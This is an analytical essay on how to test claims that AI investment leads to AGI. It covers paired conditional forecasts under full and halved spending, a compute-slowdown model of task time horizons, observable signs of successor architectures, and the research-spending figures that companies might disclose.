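One test is to ask a forecaster for the chance of AGI by a given date if spending continues, and the chance if it halves. The difference is how much the forecaster thinks the second half of the money adds to the chance. Someone who says the investment is leading to AGI but gives nearly the same number twice doesn't really believe it.

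Suppose a forecaster gives LLMs a 20% chance of reaching AGI by 2036 with continued spending, and gives another design a 15% chance if LLMs fail. The total chance of AGI is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 32%. If spending were halved, the forecaster would lower the two figures to 12% and 14%, and the total would fall to 24%. The table compares this forecaster with two others, and all the numbers are invented.

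| Forecaster | LLMs reach AGI (full / half spending) | Another design does, if LLMs don't | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts LLMs | 20% / 12% | 15% / 14% | 32% / 24% | 8 points |
| Trusts the wider search | 4% / 2% | 25% / 18% | 28% / 20% | 8 points |
| Thinks LLMs crowd out better ideas | 4% / 2% | 20% / 26% | 23% / 27% | −4 points |

The top two forecasters have the same gap, but only one of them believes the indirect claim. The other trusts LLMs and thinks spending barely affects the search for other designs. The total alone doesn't show this difference, so it is better to ask forecasters for a separate estimate for each route.

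The question also has to include the reason spending halves. If investors pull out because new models disappoint them, a forecaster will lower the estimate both because the models were disappointing and because there is less money. A rise in interest rates would be a better reason to use, since it provides little evidence about whether AI works.

"Halves" is ambiguous. Spending might drop by half once and then grow as fast as before, or its growth rate might halve permanently. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) illustrates the difference. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle dropped by half and then grew at its old rate, AI would reach month-long tasks about 0.6 years later. If the length instead took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

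Real pairs of conditional forecasts are scarce. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing power before 2026. Its forecasters answered July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them, a gap of 15 months. Only 12 people forecast, and the question concerned government restrictions rather than investment. No restrictions came, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed them.

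A pair of forecasts, one assuming the investment is made and one assuming it isn't, can show how much difference someone believes the money will make. But only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other forecast or the difference between the two.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closest to a paired forecast about spending. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the computing available for experiments. When computing grows at a steady rate, this reduces to

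future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If computing grows half as fast, horizons do too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

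Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with computing power over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't consider this result decisive.

Their assumption that computing, not the supply of researchers, limits progress is more doubtful. It rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic casts doubt on this assumption, although Anthropic's computing also grew. The model covers only LLMs as they have developed so far, so it bears only on the direct claim. Nobody seems to have published a similar pair for the discovery of a different design.

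*Thousands of AI Authors* asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs, including funding. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. Suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

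### What to watch in the meantime

Forecasts for 2036 give no feedback for ten years, and experts judge badly without feedback. Nearer events that believers and sceptics expect to turn out differently make better tests. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding such events in the debate about AI risk. Experts were asked to build branching sets of questions, choosing those whose answers would help them most in forecasting the distant outcome. Five observations seem useful for testing the claims about investment.

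The clearest sign of a successor to LLMs would be a different design that matched them using the same amount of computing power. No published study appears to make this comparison across a broad range of tasks. Transformer reports that world models already generate realistic images and help train self-driving cars, but those successes don't show how world models would compare with an LLM given the same computing power.

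A fair comparison would also need to test each design at several sizes. Suppose that, with the same amount of computing, an LLM handles 60-minute tasks and a new design handles only 10-minute tasks. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the length of task the LLM can handle by four, and the new design's by eight. The new design would overtake the LLM at about 385 times the original computing, but a funder who tested both only at the small scale would have dropped it.

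Another sign would be that frontier laboratories adopt ideas from outside LLM research. They have done this at least once, since the reasoning models of 2024 relied on reinforcement learning, which is decades older than LLMs. Google DeepMind has announced work on world models, and Meta funded V-JEPA 2. But no leading LLM developer is known to have replaced the transformer in its main model.

The source of recent advances is harder to determine. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a very simple economic model to measures of AI research output and attributes progress mainly to growth in computing. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts attributed it much more evenly to the five inputs. If growth in computing explains most of the progress, that favours the direct claim for as long as companies can afford more computing.

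Tracing particular ideas gives the indirect claim less support. The transformer and reinforcement learning both came before the LLM boom, so neither shows that LLM money produces new designs. The main advance the boom has funded, training models to reason, is a refinement of existing designs. ChatGPT is only about four years old, so the lack of new designs is only weak evidence against the claim, but it would be stronger evidence if there were still none in 2032.

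By one measure, the capability gained per unit of research has not fallen so far. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computing for research and training grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025 as the time horizons of its models, so each unit of computing added about as much to the horizon in 2025 as in 2018. If returns had diminished, horizons would have grown more slowly than computing.

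But the answer depends on what counts as research effort. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If its output per human researcher had doubled as a result, output per workday, counting human and AI workdays together, would have fallen by about 70% (2 ÷ 6.7 = 0.30). Whether that would be good or bad depends on what an AI workday costs.

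*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that learning how fast AI systems' research output per unit of computing is rising would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress could accelerate by itself. That is more than all the other unknowns together. The 45% is a rough guide because the paper's model treats computing very simply.

The final test is what happens to exploratory work when budgets fall. It can't be applied yet because budgets haven't fallen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that if revenue disappoints, companies may sharply cut spending on scaling, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. That would give companies a reason to protect research, but the cheapest algorithmic gains are probably improvements to LLMs, so the research they protect might not be exploratory.

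A fall would also affect start-ups. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Nvidia agreed in July to invest $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, which brings the total for the five companies described earlier to about $11.4 billion. More of the boom's money is therefore reaching people who may be looking for something else, but this also makes them more exposed to a fall in Nvidia's chip sales. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Ineffable Intelligence will have raised $4.5 billion by the end of 2028, with a 10% chance that it raises nothing beyond its first $1.1 billion.

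| Observation | Would count against the direct claim | Would count against the indirect claim | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another design matches LLMs at equal cost | Little: LLMs might still reach AGI later | Well-funded attempts keep failing until 2032 | Anyone can run small comparisons; full-scale ones need a large company |
| Laboratories adopt outside ideas | A leading developer replaces the transformer because LLMs have stopped improving | Main models in 2032 still contain no such ideas | Public for open models, private for the rest |
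| Origin of advances | The largest gains come from methods that can't be added to an LLM | The next design owes nothing to the boom's money, people or computers | Mostly public, once people publish |
| Capability per unit of research | It falls for several years running | Exploratory research yields less and less | Outsiders can estimate the total, but not the exploratory part |
| Exploratory work when budgets fall | Doesn't bear on it | Companies cut it faster than everything else | Companies; papers and job moves give hints |

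### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can already rewrite the claims, ask for paired forecasts, run small comparisons, and follow start-up funding and inventors' careers. They can't run the tests that bear most directly on the indirect claim, because those depend on how laboratories divide their research.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that algorithmic progress is especially hard to forecast when it comes from techniques that companies keep private. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how much they spend running AI models for different kinds of work, and how that changes over time. Without this, economists have to rely on surveys of how productive people feel. A METR survey of technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff.

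It would help a lot if AI companies published two percentages each year: the share of their research computing that goes to work with no planned product, and the share that goes to networks other than transformers. They could do this without revealing their methods. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that an outside group can inspect a company's private records and publish a summary, even with redactions.

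Companies would first have to agree on the categories, and each would have an incentive to classify its own work favorably. A laboratory that wanted to impress investors with its long-term research could call an ordinary experiment exploratory. The figure for networks other than transformers would be harder to inflate, because an auditor could check which networks the chips had trained.
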